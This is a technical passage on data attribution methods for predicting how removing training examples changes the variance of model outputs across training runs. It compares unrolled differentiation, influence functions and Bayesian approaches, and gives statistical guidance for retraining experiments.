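| Variance | 5 | 0.625 | 2.125 |

The covariance between output and shift is −1.75, so the variance changes by $2\times(-1.75)+0.625=-2.875$, from 5 to 2.125. The mean stays at 5, so a method that scored examples only by their effect on the mean would give this one a score of zero.

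The variance influence of a group isn't the sum of its members' variance influences. To a first approximation, the shift from removing several examples is the sum of their separate shifts. If $c$ examples all had the shifts in the table, removing them together would give a variance of $5-3.5c+0.625c^2$. The variance would be 0.125 for three examples but 6.5 for six, which is more than before any removal, because the larger shifts move the runs past one another. A developer choosing a group should therefore add up the shifts and then compute the variance, rather than take the examples with the lowest individual scores.

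If the estimated shifts contain random errors with variance $v$ that are unrelated to the outputs, the errors largely cancel in an average over many runs. But they add $v$ to the predicted variance, however many runs there are, so a noisy method makes removals look less helpful than they are.

### An example that matters without moving the mean

Mlodozeniec and colleagues illustrate the difference with a one-dimensional regression, in which networks learn a curve from a small set of points and the measurement is the curve's height at one test input. The most important training point is $x_{30}$ by mean influence but $x_{31}$ by Wasserstein influence. Removing $x_{31}$ moves the average output only modestly but makes the outputs of different runs spread much further apart.

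This point is worth keeping because removing it makes training less repeatable, as removing an example does in the linear model of the previous section. A Wasserstein score has no sign, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to keep or delete such a point.

The definitions also rank larger sets of data differently. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this on two small networks, one that predicts the strength of concrete and one that classifies handwritten digits. They drew 20 random subsets of the training data, each missing 10% of the examples, and trained 50 models on each subset. They then ranked the subsets by each kind of influence and checked how much the top 10% of the rankings overlapped.

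| Network | Mean and Wasserstein | Mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 47% | 8% |
| Handwritten digits | 54% | 11% |

Two unrelated rankings would overlap by 10% on average, so the size of a subset's mean influence was almost no help in predicting its variance influence. Noise may partly explain the low overlap. A variance estimated from 50 runs has a relative error of about 20%, and removing a random tenth of the data may well change the variance by less than that. In that case, even two repeats of the variance ranking would overlap little.

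### Following the effect through training

Unrolled differentiation estimates a run's shift by tracking how the example affects every step of that run. Suppose the program multiplies the gradient of example $k$ by $1-\varepsilon$ each time the example appears in a batch. At $\varepsilon=0$ the example counts fully, and at $\varepsilon=1$ it has no effect. Let $u_t$ be the derivative of the weights $w_t$ with respect to $\varepsilon$. It starts at zero, because the starting weights don't depend on the data. Differentiating the update rule gives

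$$u_{t+1}=\Big(I-\frac{\eta_t}{B}\sum_{n\in S_t}\nabla^2\ell_n(w_t)\Big)u_t+\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\mathbf{1}[k\in S_t]\,\nabla\ell_k(w_t)$$

The last term adds a new contribution whenever example $k$ is in the batch, and it has the opposite sign to the step that the example caused. The first term carries earlier contributions forward, and the curvature of the loss shrinks or amplifies them, as it does any small difference between two runs. At the end of training, the estimated shift in the measurement is

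$$s=\nabla m(w_T)^\top u_T$$

The paper's algorithm divides the derivative by $N$, but this division is unnecessary in an implementation because $\varepsilon=1$ already corresponds to full removal in the paper's printed recursion, as it does in the one above.

The recursion runs alongside training, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. Each candidate example or group needs its own $u_t$, with as many numbers as the network has weights. For a network with a million weights, that is 4 megabytes per candidate, or 200 gigabytes for 50,000 candidates. An optimizer with momentum doubles this, because the program must also track the derivative of the momentum. Each candidate also adds computation to every step. The method therefore suits a short list of candidates or a few large groups.

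*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the same derivative backwards, starting from one query's measurement on the finished model and working back through the stored training run to the first step. One such pass gives the shifts for every training example at once, but only for one query and one run. In practice it takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so one query and 50 runs take 150 to 250 times the compute of training once. Retraining 50 times with one candidate left out takes 50 times the compute of training once, so the backward pass takes less compute when there are more than about five candidates.

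Running a separate pass for each query takes compute proportional to the number of queries. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this compute by choosing a few informative weighted sums of the queries' shifts and approximately reconstructing the separate shifts from them. One backward pass can return any such sum, but each sum also requires an extra forward pass through training.

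They don't apply this to variance, but variance is a convenient case. Ignoring the small $\operatorname{Var}(s)$ term, removing example $k$ changes the run-to-run variance, averaged over $Q$ queries, by

$$\frac{2}{RQ}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}(m_{rq}-\bar m_q)\,s_{rqk}$$

For each run, the inner sum is a weighted sum of shifts, and the weights are known once all the models have finished training. One backward pass per run would therefore be enough to score every training example for its effect on the average variance, however many queries there are.

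The backward method can overflow on long training runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied it to a language model with 86 million weights, trained for 30,518 steps. The derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of at least $10^{52}$ over the run. 32-bit floating-point numbers only go up to about $10^{38}$, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. They got usable scores only by restricting the method to short stretches of training, typically 100 steps.

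Even when it doesn't overflow, a derivative that grows exponentially can't describe what would happen if the example were actually removed. Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between two real runs doesn't grow exponentially. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) identifies the learning rate and the number of remaining steps as the main influences on this kind of error.

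### Influence functions

Influence functions use only the final weights. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the average loss $L(w)$, where the gradient is zero. Removing example $k$ subtracts $\ell_k/N$ from the loss, which leaves a small gradient of $-\nabla\ell_k/N$ at the old minimum. The weights must then move by some $\delta$ until the gradient is zero again. For a small move, the gradient changes by $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $L$, so

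$$H\delta=\frac1N\nabla\ell_k,\qquad \delta=\frac1N H^{-1}\nabla\ell_k,\qquad s=\frac1N\nabla m^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_k$$

The inverse makes the weights move far in directions where the loss is nearly flat and only a little where it is steep.

For a network with a million weights, $H$ has $10^{12}$ entries. Storing it would take 4 terabytes, and it would still have to be inverted, so researchers approximate it. A leading method is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which ignores curvature between different layers and builds each layer's block from two much smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a block of $10^{12}$ entries, but its two factors have only a million each. EK-FAC then corrects the curvature along the directions defined by the two factors. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*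 (2025) describes a slower method that starts from EK-FAC and refines the result over many iterations.

Two details matter more for variance than for the mean. Flat directions have curvature close to zero, and rounding errors can turn a zero into a tiny number whose inverse is enormous. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore discard any curvature below one ten-thousandth of the layer's largest. They also found that EK-FAC could misestimate the overall size of the shifts by a large factor. This error doesn't change a ranking by mean influence, because every score is off by the same factor. But if the shifts in the four-run example were six times too large, the predicted variance would be 6.5 instead of 2.125, and a helpful removal would look harmful. They correct the error by rescaling the approximation until it agrees with the true Hessian on the gradients of the training examples, which needs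 no retraining.

### Where the two methods disagree

The methods can give different results for variance in the one-number model from the previous section, which has nine targets at 0 and one at 10. The table compares the true values from that section with each method's predictions, calculated exactly. With all ten targets, the average is 1 and the variance is 0.47.

| Target removed | | True value | Unrolled differentiation | Influence function |
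|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 | Average | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| | Variance | 0 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| One of the 0s | Average | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| | Variance | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Both methods predict the averages well. Unrolled differentiation also predicts the variances, because it follows each run's history. Whenever a run draws the 10, its value jumps up and its tracked derivative jumps down by the same amount. Runs that drew the 10 recently therefore have high outputs and strongly negative shifts, and this negative covariance narrows the spread.

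The influence function uses only the final value of $\theta$. For the outlier, the shift it predicts is $(\theta-10)/10$, which is slightly less negative for runs that end with a higher $\theta$, so it predicts that the spread will widen by 21%. It predicts the same widening for an ordinary target. In this model, all the variance comes from which targets the run drew last, and the final value of $\theta$ isn't enough to determine those. The retraining tests by Mlodozeniec and colleagues are consistent with this, since only unrolled differentiation captured changes in variance.

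### What the two theorems prove

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove two results that connect influence functions to the distribution over runs. One says that if training goes on long enough, the derivative from unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function at the minimum the run has reached, plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. The main assumptions, in plain words, are:

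- The loss is smooth, and training uses plain stochastic gradient descent with an independent random batch at each step.
- The learning rate shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that training never stalls.
- The weights and the tracked derivative stay bounded, and the run settles at a local minimum, not a saddle point.
- At a minimum, the removed example doesn't push the weights along the flat directions.
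- In every other direction, the curvature stays clear of zero, and nearby paths descend to a minimum reasonably quickly.

Traditional derivations assumed a loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have. This theorem allows many minima, and different runs can end in different ones. It is consistent with the one-number example because that model had a constant learning rate. If the learning rate had shrunk, every run would have ended at 1 and there would have been no variance to predict.

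For a small network trained on the concrete data, the two methods' predictions for 103 test inputs reached a correlation of about 90% late in training, and the flat directions hardly affected the predictions. This is good evidence that influence functions can estimate the average effect of a removal, but weaker evidence for estimating its effect on variance, which depends on how the shifts for one input differ between runs rather than how shifts differ between inputs.

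The other theorem instead assumes that the final weights follow a Boltzmann distribution. Weights with loss $L(w)$ then have probability proportional to $e^{-\beta L(w)}$, so a large $\beta$ concentrates the distribution on the lowest minima. Removing an example changes the loss and therefore the distribution. We can try to imitate this change by moving every set of weights a small distance. According to the theorem, in the limit of large $\beta$ and for small changes in the example's weight in the loss, no smooth rule for moving them gets closer to the new distribution, measured by KL divergence, than the influence function does.

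This result assumes that the removed example has the same loss at all the lowest minima. Removing it then gives none of them an advantage, which excludes one of the main ways removing data could make runs agree. In the question-forming language models, for example, the mix of statements affected how many runs learned each grammatical rule.

Suppose removing data there would raise the share of runs that answer a question correctly from 50% to 95%, which would greatly reduce the variance. Each finished model has settled firmly on its own rule, so its estimated shift would be close to zero, and so would the predicted change in variance. A derivative describes how a run moves within its valley, but it doesn't show whether the removal would have sent the run to a different one.

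Mlodozeniec and colleagues recognize that retrained models can end up in entirely different regions, even with every seed fixed, and see this as a reason to predict distributions rather than individual models. If as many runs switch one way as the other, the predicted distribution can still be right even though the prediction for each run is wrong. This argument does not hold when removing data makes one solution more common, which is the case a developer would most like to find.

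### Influence as a covariance

A Bayesian approach avoids both the Hessian and the need to move any weights. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, start from a probability distribution over weights that gives more probability to weights that fit the data:

$$p(w)\propto \varphi(w)\exp\Big(-\sum_{n}\beta_n\ell_n(w)\Big)$$

Here $\varphi$ is a prior distribution and $\beta_n$ is the importance of example $n$, normally 1. Raising $\beta_k$ makes weights less probable if their loss on example $k$ is above average, and more probable if it is below. The average of any measurement therefore changes at the rate

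$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[m]}{d\beta_k}=-\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_k,m)$$

Removing the example lowers $\beta_k$ from 1 to 0, so to first order the average of $m$ changes by $+\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_k,m)$. Kreer and colleagues use this rule only for averages, but it also gives the change in variance.

1. Write the variance as $\mathbb{E}[m^2]-\bar m^2$, where $\bar m=\mathbb{E}[m]$.
2. By the same rule, removal changes $\mathbb{E}[m^2]$ by $\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_k,m^2)$ and $\bar m^2$ by $2\bar m\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_k,m)$.
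3. The difference is $\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_k,\,m^2-2\bar m m)$. Adding the constant $\bar m^2$ leaves a covariance unchanged, so this equals $\operatorname{Cov}\big(\ell_k,(m-\bar m)^2\big)$.

Written as an average, with $\bar\ell_k$ for the mean loss on the example,

$$\Delta\operatorname{Var}(m)\approx\mathbb{E}\big[(m-\bar m)^2(\ell_k-\bar\ell_k)\big]$$

Removing an example reduces the variance if the models with unusual outputs fit that example better than the other models do, because those unusual models become less probable without it. If they fit the example worse, removing it makes them more probable and increases the variance.

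Suppose the four equally likely models with outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8 have losses of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 on the example. The squared output deviations are 9, 1, 1 and 9, and the loss deviations are −0.2, +0.2, +0.2 and −0.2. Their average product is −0.8, so the predicted variance is 5 − 0.8 = 4.2. The exact answer, found by multiplying each model's probability by $e^{\ell_k}$ and rescaling, is 4.21. The four outputs keep their values and only their probabilities change, so in principle this formula can capture a removal that makes one solution more common, which the shift methods miss.

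The practical version loses much of that advantage. Nobody can sample the full distribution for a large network, so Kreer and colleagues add a term that pulls the weights back towards one trained model. They then sample weights near that model using gradient steps plus random noise, record the losses on the training examples and queries for each sample, and compute the covariances. To a first approximation, the result equals an influence function with extra curvature added in every direction. It describes variance around one model, which isn't the same as variance across training runs.

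EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method on a small image classifier, but the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster on the largest language models tested, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries. Nobody yet knows a principled way to choose some of the Bayesian method's settings, such as the strength of the pull and the sampling temperature.

A researcher could instead apply the variance formula to separately trained models, which would require only their outputs and their losses on the training examples. This assumes that training samples models from Kreer and colleagues' distribution, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. The estimates would also be noisy. With 50 runs, roughly normal outputs and no true effect, the standard error is about 0.2 times the output variance times the standard deviation of the example's loss. Among 50,000 candidates, the most negative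 score could easily be four standard errors below zero by chance.

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score examples by how much their removal increases the entropy, or uncertainty, of the prediction for a query. For a normal distribution, the increase in entropy is half the logarithm of the ratio of the new variance to the old, so this score is closely related to variance influence. But they calculate the entropy with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that stands in for the network. If the Gaussian process's settings are fixed, removing data can never reduce its predictive variance, so the score can be used to identify examples that hold predictions steady, like $x_{31}$, but not examples whose removal would narrow the spread.

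### Whether training noise has anything to do with the data

Ilyas and Engstrom take what looks like the opposite view of randomness. They write the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f$ for the output $f$ of a model trained on a given dataset as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(f)$$

A better attribution method can reduce the first term but not the second, which comes from the seed and which they call "fundamentally unattributable to data". They therefore fix the starting weights, the data order and every other random choice, which makes the variance zero. They then ask how this particular model would have turned out with different data.

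The claim is correct for the output of a single run. If four seeds give 2, 4, 6 and 8 on the same dataset, nothing in the dataset can explain why the third seed gave 6. But $\operatorname{Var}(f)$ is a property of the dataset and the training procedure, so it is the same for every attribution method and can still differ between datasets. In the one-number model, no one can predict from the ten targets whether a run will end above or below 1, yet removing the outlier reduces the variance from 0.47 to zero. The two papers don't contradict each other, because Ilyas and Engstrom study how the data affected one model, while Mlodozeniec and colleagues study its effect on the distribution of models across runs.

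MAGIC can also be used to study how training examples affect the distribution of results across runs. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging accurate single-model predictions over many seeds would give accurate predictions of the average. Taking the variance of those predictions instead would give variance influence. However, a method that describes the distribution correctly can still be wrong about each run.

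Scores from a single run can't replace measurements across many runs. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of training text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and the rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. *f-INE* (2025) also reports that influence scores vary between runs, and warns that deleting data based on scores from one run may backfire in the next. Removing data can change the spread only if its effect varies between runs, because a shift that is the same in every run leaves the spread unchanged. But measuring how that effect covaries with the output takes many runs, and most of the set-ups that Lee and colleagues scored had only one seed.

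Types of data behaved more consistently across runs than single examples did. Worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts repeatedly made up 2.1 to 2.6 times their normal share of both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks. Groups of similar examples may therefore be better candidates for a variance study than single ones.

MAGIC is also hard to use for this purpose because it requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard recipes don't. They suggest, as one workaround, training for a few hundred steps and treating the result as a fixed starting point. But networks are most sensitive to small disturbances at the very start of training, so runs that share those steps may differ much less than ordinary retrainings do. The scores would then describe the smaller spread.

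## Removing the chosen examples, retraining and checking the result

An influence score only predicts the effect of removing an example, so to find out whether removing some examples makes a model more repeatable, a developer has to remove them, retrain many times and measure the spread again. In an early version of their paper, Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed using influence scores to choose examples to remove for this purpose, and supported the idea with one small demonstration. A later version moves the demonstration to an appendix and gives more space to removing data to improve accuracy.

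### A procedure for the test

1. Choose the target queries and the measurement. Set aside other queries that play no part in choosing examples.
2. Train a set of scoring runs on the full dataset, and use them to rank the training examples by their predicted effect on variance.
3. Fix the number of examples to remove, and build the datasets in the table below.
4. Train models on every dataset with fresh seeds, the same number of steps and the same learning-rate schedule.
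5. Compute each query's variance across the runs on each dataset. Compare the datasets separately on the target queries and the held-out ones.
6. Report accuracy and the shift in the average prediction beside the variance.

| Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Full dataset | Gives the spread before any removal |
| Without the examples chosen by variance influence | Tests the method |
| Without the same number of random examples | Measures the effect of simply having less data |
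| Without the same number chosen by mean influence | Tests whether ranking by variance adds anything to ordinary data cleaning |

The most important comparison is between removing the chosen examples and removing random ones. Near the double-descent peak, removing any 40 of 90 examples can cut the variance to a tenth, so a drop relative to the full dataset is weak evidence that the scores work. One random set might be unusual, so it is better to use several, such as ten sets with seven runs each. The variance should be computed within each set and then averaged, because pooling all 70 runs would also include differences between the sets. If the chosen examples come mostly from one class, the random sets should have the same class balance.

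The full-data group needs new seeds because the scoring runs have already influenced the choices. Suppose a developer measures 1,000 queries over 50 runs and targets the ten with the highest estimated variance. Even if all 1,000 have the same true variance, the estimates for those ten will be about 60% too high on average. The measured variance would then fall by nearly 40% in new runs, even with no change to the data.

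The choice of examples can fit chance patterns in the same way. Fifty runs give only 50 outputs for a query, and with thousands of candidate examples, some combination of their estimated shifts will offset almost any pattern in those outputs. The predicted variance could therefore be close to zero even if removing the examples has no effect. A quick check before retraining is to choose the examples using half of the scoring runs and compute the predicted change in variance on the other half. If the predicted drop disappears, there is little point in retraining.

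After removing data, a researcher can keep either the number of training steps or the number of passes through the data the same, but not both. Mlodozeniec and colleagues kept the number of steps the same, so after they removed 10% of the data, each remaining example appeared about 11% more often. To avoid this repetition, Satter, Islam and Islam (2026), in *Pruning DNA Sequence*, kept the number of passes the same and trained for fewer steps, without adjusting the learning-rate schedule. One of their runs stopped after 110,000 of 500,000 planned steps. If the schedule falls linearly to zero, the learning rate was still at 83% of its peak at that point.

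Stopping training while the learning rate is still high would distort the variance measurement, because it leaves more batch noise in the weights. Keeping the original number of training steps is safer. Each remaining example then appears 11% more often, but the same is true in the random-removal group, so comparing the two groups corrects for the extra repetition.

Reporting variance alone can make a harmful removal look successful. Suppose the probability of the correct class averages 0.70 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and a removal changes these to 0.50 and 0.10. The variance falls by three-quarters, but the expected squared distance from 1 doubles, from $0.30^2+0.20^2=0.13$ to $0.50^2+0.10^2=0.26$.

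### Lower variance on handwritten digits

Mlodozeniec and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network with three hidden layers, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. They used influence functions to find training examples whose removal should change a measurement's variance a lot and its mean only a little. When they retrained without the examples chosen to reduce the variance, the variance fell. These examples differed from those that influence functions picked for their effect on the mean.

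This is direct but thin evidence that choosing which data to train on can make a prediction more repeatable. The paper shows the drop in a figure, but its text doesn't give the size or compare it with random removal. The network also trained for only 1,560 steps with batches of 64, which is less than two passes through MNIST if it used all 60,000 training images. Networks trained so briefly can differ in ways that longer training would remove, so the result may not hold for networks trained to convergence.

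### Ranking subsets by their effect on variance

A wider test by the same researchers gave a less favourable result for influence functions. They trained 50 models on each of the 20 random subsets described in the previous section, or 1,000 for each of the two networks (concrete and MNIST), plus 50 on the full data. For each subset $i$, they compared the measured change in variance $\Delta_i$ with the predicted change $\hat\Delta_i$:

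$$\text{score}=\operatorname{Spearman}\big(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_{20}\,;\ \hat\Delta_1,\dots,\hat\Delta_{20}\big)$$

Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Only unrolled differentiation captured the changes in variance. No version of influence functions did, including the one with the exact Hessian.

Scores based on the mean can't replace this test, because the rankings by mean influence and variance influence overlapped only about as much as chance would predict. Scores based on the mean also didn't show some differences between methods. Ignoring the curvature between groups of weights changed only the Wasserstein distance score. Rescaling the EK-FAC approximation slightly improved the scores for variance and Wasserstein distance but didn't change the score for the mean.

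In another test on the concrete data, the researchers removed a random tenth of the examples and used unrolled differentiation to predict the outputs of models retrained without them. The predictions were closer to the retrained models' actual outputs than the original outputs were, both on average and in Wasserstein distance. Correctly predicting the shift in the average could produce both results, so they don't show that the method predicted the spread.

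### How noise lowers a validation score

Even a perfect prediction gets a low score if the retraining results are noisy. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, study this for the usual test of attribution methods, which correlates predicted outputs with the average outputs of models retrained on random subsets. Let $\lambda$ be the variance due to the training seed divided by the variance of the true averages between subsets. With $R$ seeds per subset, the expected correlation is

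$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

where $\rho$ is what the correlation would be without seed noise. The table applies the formula to a perfect method ($\rho=1$) with their estimates of $\lambda$.

| Model and data | $\lambda$ | 1 seed per subset | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT, matching questions to answers | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
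| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10 with five seeds per subset, seed variance would give even a perfect method a mediocre score. Vary and colleagues correct for this by training at least two models per subset, estimating the seed variance from their differences and subtracting it. In their experiments, this reproduced the standard five-seed score with half to a fifth as many retrainings. They also correct a bias in Spearman correlation that arises with few subsets. On CIFAR-10, estimates from 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as those from 96 without it.

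These savings apply to tests of the average prediction, where run-to-run variance is noise to subtract. A test of variance influence has to measure that variance, and an estimate from two seeds has a relative error of about 140%. Suppose the true variances of 20 random subsets differ by about 5%. With 50 seeds per subset, each estimate has an error of about 20%, so the noise ratio in the formula is $(0.20/0.05)^2=16$ and a perfect method would score about $1/\sqrt{17}=0.24$. Raising that score to 0.7 would take about 800 seeds per subset.

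Vary and colleagues have published the outputs of their retrained models, including those for 300 subsets of CIFAR-10. A researcher could use these outputs to check whether training-run variance differs at all between random subsets, without training new models.

### Reconciling the two results

Removing examples selected with influence functions lowered variance on MNIST, but influence functions failed to rank random subsets by their effect on variance. These results are compatible because the ranking test is much harder. A random tenth of the data contains examples that raise variance and examples that lower it, and their effects largely cancel. The 20 subsets therefore probably have similar effects on variance, which makes them hard to rank. In the MNIST demonstration, the researchers could select examples with unusually strong predicted effects. A method with large errors may still get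 the direction right in such extreme cases.

Noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because unrolled differentiation matched the same measurements better. It follows each run's history, which can contain information about variance that the final weights lack, as the one-number example in the previous section showed.

Unrolled differentiation's advantage may be overstated. The 50 models trained on each subset had different seeds, but the paper doesn't say whether those seeds were separate from the ones used for the full-data runs. If they were the same, unrolled differentiation may have predicted effects specific to those 50 seeds in addition to the true variance. Repeating the experiment with new seeds would settle this.

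For now, influence functions are a reasonable way to shortlist groups of examples to remove from a large model's training data, provided that each group is then tested by retraining without it. For a small model, unrolled differentiation is better supported by the evidence.

### Removing images to lower the loss

In the later version's main removal experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained ten image transformers on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used influence functions to choose 5,000 for removal. They chose the images whose removal should lower the validation loss the most, regardless of the effect on variance, so the experiment did not test repeatability. They compared two ways of choosing these images.

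| Method | Images removed | Data for retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Single-run scores | The 5,000 that looked most harmful to one model | A different dataset for each of the ten models |
| Averaged scores | The 5,000 that looked most harmful on average over the ten models | The same dataset for all ten models |

Both methods improved accuracy and validation loss compared with the full dataset, and averaged scores helped more. The researchers used the full dataset as their baseline because removing images at random would make the models worse. That baseline is fair for accuracy, but a study of variance would still need a comparison group of models trained with images removed at random.

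The experiment gives little information about the spread. With ten runs per group, the variance would have to fall by about 74% for the drop to be two standard errors from zero. When the scores come from single runs, each model also has its own training set, so the differences between those ten models include the effect of training on different data.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues see the advantage of averaged scores as evidence that influence functions predict the distribution over runs better than they predict a particular run. They argue that if the single-run predictions were perfect, choosing separate images for each model should work at least as well as choosing one shared set. This is plausible, but averaging ten sets of scores also reduces their random error, which could produce the same advantage.

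### Removing a single example

Earlier researchers found that influence functions hardly predicted the effect of removing one example, with correlations close to zero. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that these tests were too noisy, because removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution over runs.

They tested this on the concrete data by removing each of four training examples in turn and training 500 models without it. They also trained 500 models on the full dataset, with separate seeds, and used unrolled differentiation to predict the effect of each removal. Predictions for individual runs were almost unrelated to the retrained outputs. But when they averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation between the predicted and true means approached 90%.

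This supports their argument that noise can hide a real effect. It is weaker evidence that the method is accurate, since a correlation over only four examples has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. The result also concerns means rather than variance. Even with 500 runs with the example and 500 without it, removing an example would have to lower the variance by about 16% for the drop to be two standard errors from zero. Few single examples are likely to matter that much, so a variance study should remove groups of examples.

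### Scores that change between runs

The list of examples to remove may itself depend on chance. In *f-INE*, the researchers trained a small network on handwritten digits and swapped the positions of two training images of the same class, leaving the rest of the order alone. One of the images got a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. Three common scoring methods also selected quite different sets of examples when the data order changed.

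The paper measures the agreement between two lists of chosen examples by Jaccard similarity, the number of examples in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Before a removal experiment, a researcher can split the scoring runs into halves, make a list from each and compare the lists with the same measure. Two random lists of 5,000 images out of 50,000 would share about 500, for a similarity of about 0.05. If the real lists are hardly more similar than that, there are too few scoring runs or the scores are too noisy to justify retraining.

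*f-INE* proposes a more stable influence score based on a hypothesis test. Examples score higher when it is easier to tell, from one output of a randomly chosen run, whether the training data included them. Measuring this directly would take hundreds of retrainings with the examples and hundreds without, so the paper estimates it from gradients collected over the steps of a single run.

The final score, $\mu$, represents how hard it is to tell a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean $\mu$ and the same variance. No value of $\mu$ naturally describes a removal that changes only the spread. The method's stability therefore helps find examples that shift the average, but doesn't make $\mu$ a score for variance.

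An example in the paper shows why the distinction matters. Removing one training example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points. Removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and does nothing in the rest. The average effect is 0.1 points in both cases, but the second effect has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across runs. If this variation is unrelated to the other variation in accuracy, it makes accuracy less repeatable.

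### Why reusing a seed doesn't pair the runs

It is tempting to save runs by training with seeds 1 to 50 before the removal and the same seeds afterwards, then comparing the results seed by seed. This helps only if the two runs with a given seed stay similar. If their outputs have correlation $\rho$ and are roughly normal, the standard error of the log variance ratio becomes

$$2\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{R-1}}$$

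The study would need about 19% as many runs as one with separate seeds if $\rho=0.9$, and 91% as many if $\rho=0.3$.

In practice, the correlation is probably often small. Even if the remaining examples keep their order, deleting one moves every later example forward by one place, so the first example of each later batch moves into the batch before it. If the program reshuffles the shorter dataset, the whole order changes.

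A program could avoid this by leaving the removed examples in their batches and multiplying their loss by zero. But the removal would still change the network's weights slightly, and changing one bit of one weight made most of Summers and Dinneen's networks differ in their predictions about as much as networks with different seeds.

Pairing may work better for fine-tuning from a pre-trained network, where small disturbances usually have less effect. A researcher can estimate $\rho$ from a pilot with a few dozen seeds. If $\rho$ is close to zero, fresh seeds are just as efficient and avoid reusing the runs used to choose the examples.

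### Too few repeats

Satter and colleagues' DNA study was a careful removal experiment, but it left seed noise unresolved. They trained language models on DNA and, after each pass through the data, dropped the sequences that the model already predicted well. They then fine-tuned the models on other genetic tasks. Scores are Matthews correlations multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

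The study includes a random-removal group, which many data-cleaning studies lack. On one set of tasks, the model scored 71.6 with the full data, 70.5 when dropping easy sequences cut processing by about 77%, and 68.1 when random removal cut it by a similar amount. The groups also differed in timing, because the random sequences were absent from the start while the easy ones were dropped gradually. Timing matters in this setting, as four schedules that all cut processing by 50% scored between 69.7 and 72.0.

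Most of these results come from one seed per setting. In separate repeats, the largest standard deviation across runs was 0.6 points. If two single runs each have that standard deviation, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.85 points. Satter and colleagues conclude that their biggest reported gain from pruning, 1.2 points, is larger than the run-to-run variation, but it is only 1.4 times the standard deviation of that difference and is the best of many comparisons.

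The results for different pruning thresholds look noisy too. The researchers dropped sequences whose accuracy was above a threshold. The score rose from 70.5 to 72.0 when they lowered the threshold from 70% to 60%, but fell again at lower thresholds. If pruning had a smooth effect, the score would be unlikely to jump like this.

These repeats are even less informative about whether pruning changes the spread. Suppose a researcher trained three models with pruning and three without, and the unpruned models had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires one variance to be 39 times the other, so the pruned models' standard deviation would have to be below 0.10. Halving the standard deviation would be a large practical improvement, but it would be far from statistically significant.

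### Gains confined to the chosen queries

A removal can make the target queries more repeatable and other queries less so. The scores are used to find examples whose shifts bring the runs together on the targets, which makes the covariance between outputs and shifts strongly negative. On an unrelated query, there is no reason for the covariance to be negative, but the shifts still vary between runs, which widens the spread.

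In the invented four-run example from the previous section, the output variance fell from 5 to 2.125. On another query with the same starting variance, shifts that varied as much but had no covariance with the original output would raise the variance to 5.625. The average variance would rise if there were more than about four or five such queries for every target.

Held-out queries should therefore include inputs similar to the targets and a random sample of ordinary inputs. If the spread narrows only on the targets, the developer has adjusted the dataset to a few inputs and can't expect new ones to benefit. If it also narrows on similar inputs, the removed examples may have been causing a wider disagreement, such as the one between the two grammatical rules in the question-forming models. A developer who cares about only a few known inputs might accept an improvement limited to those, but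 should still check how much less repeatable the model has become on other inputs.

### Counting the training runs

With 50 runs per group, any drop of less than about 43% in one query's variance is within two standard errors of zero, so most studies need more runs. The table gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a drop, assuming roughly normal outputs. The totals include the four groups in the procedure and 50 scoring runs.

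| True drop in one query's variance | Runs per group | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66 | 314 |
| 30% | 248 | 1,042 |
| 20% | 630 | 2,570 |

Heavy-tailed outputs like those in the collection of 1,000 CIFAR-10 networks would require nearly four times as many runs per group. A researcher who chose the targets for their large spread, or tested several removal sizes, should also confirm the best result with a new set of runs.

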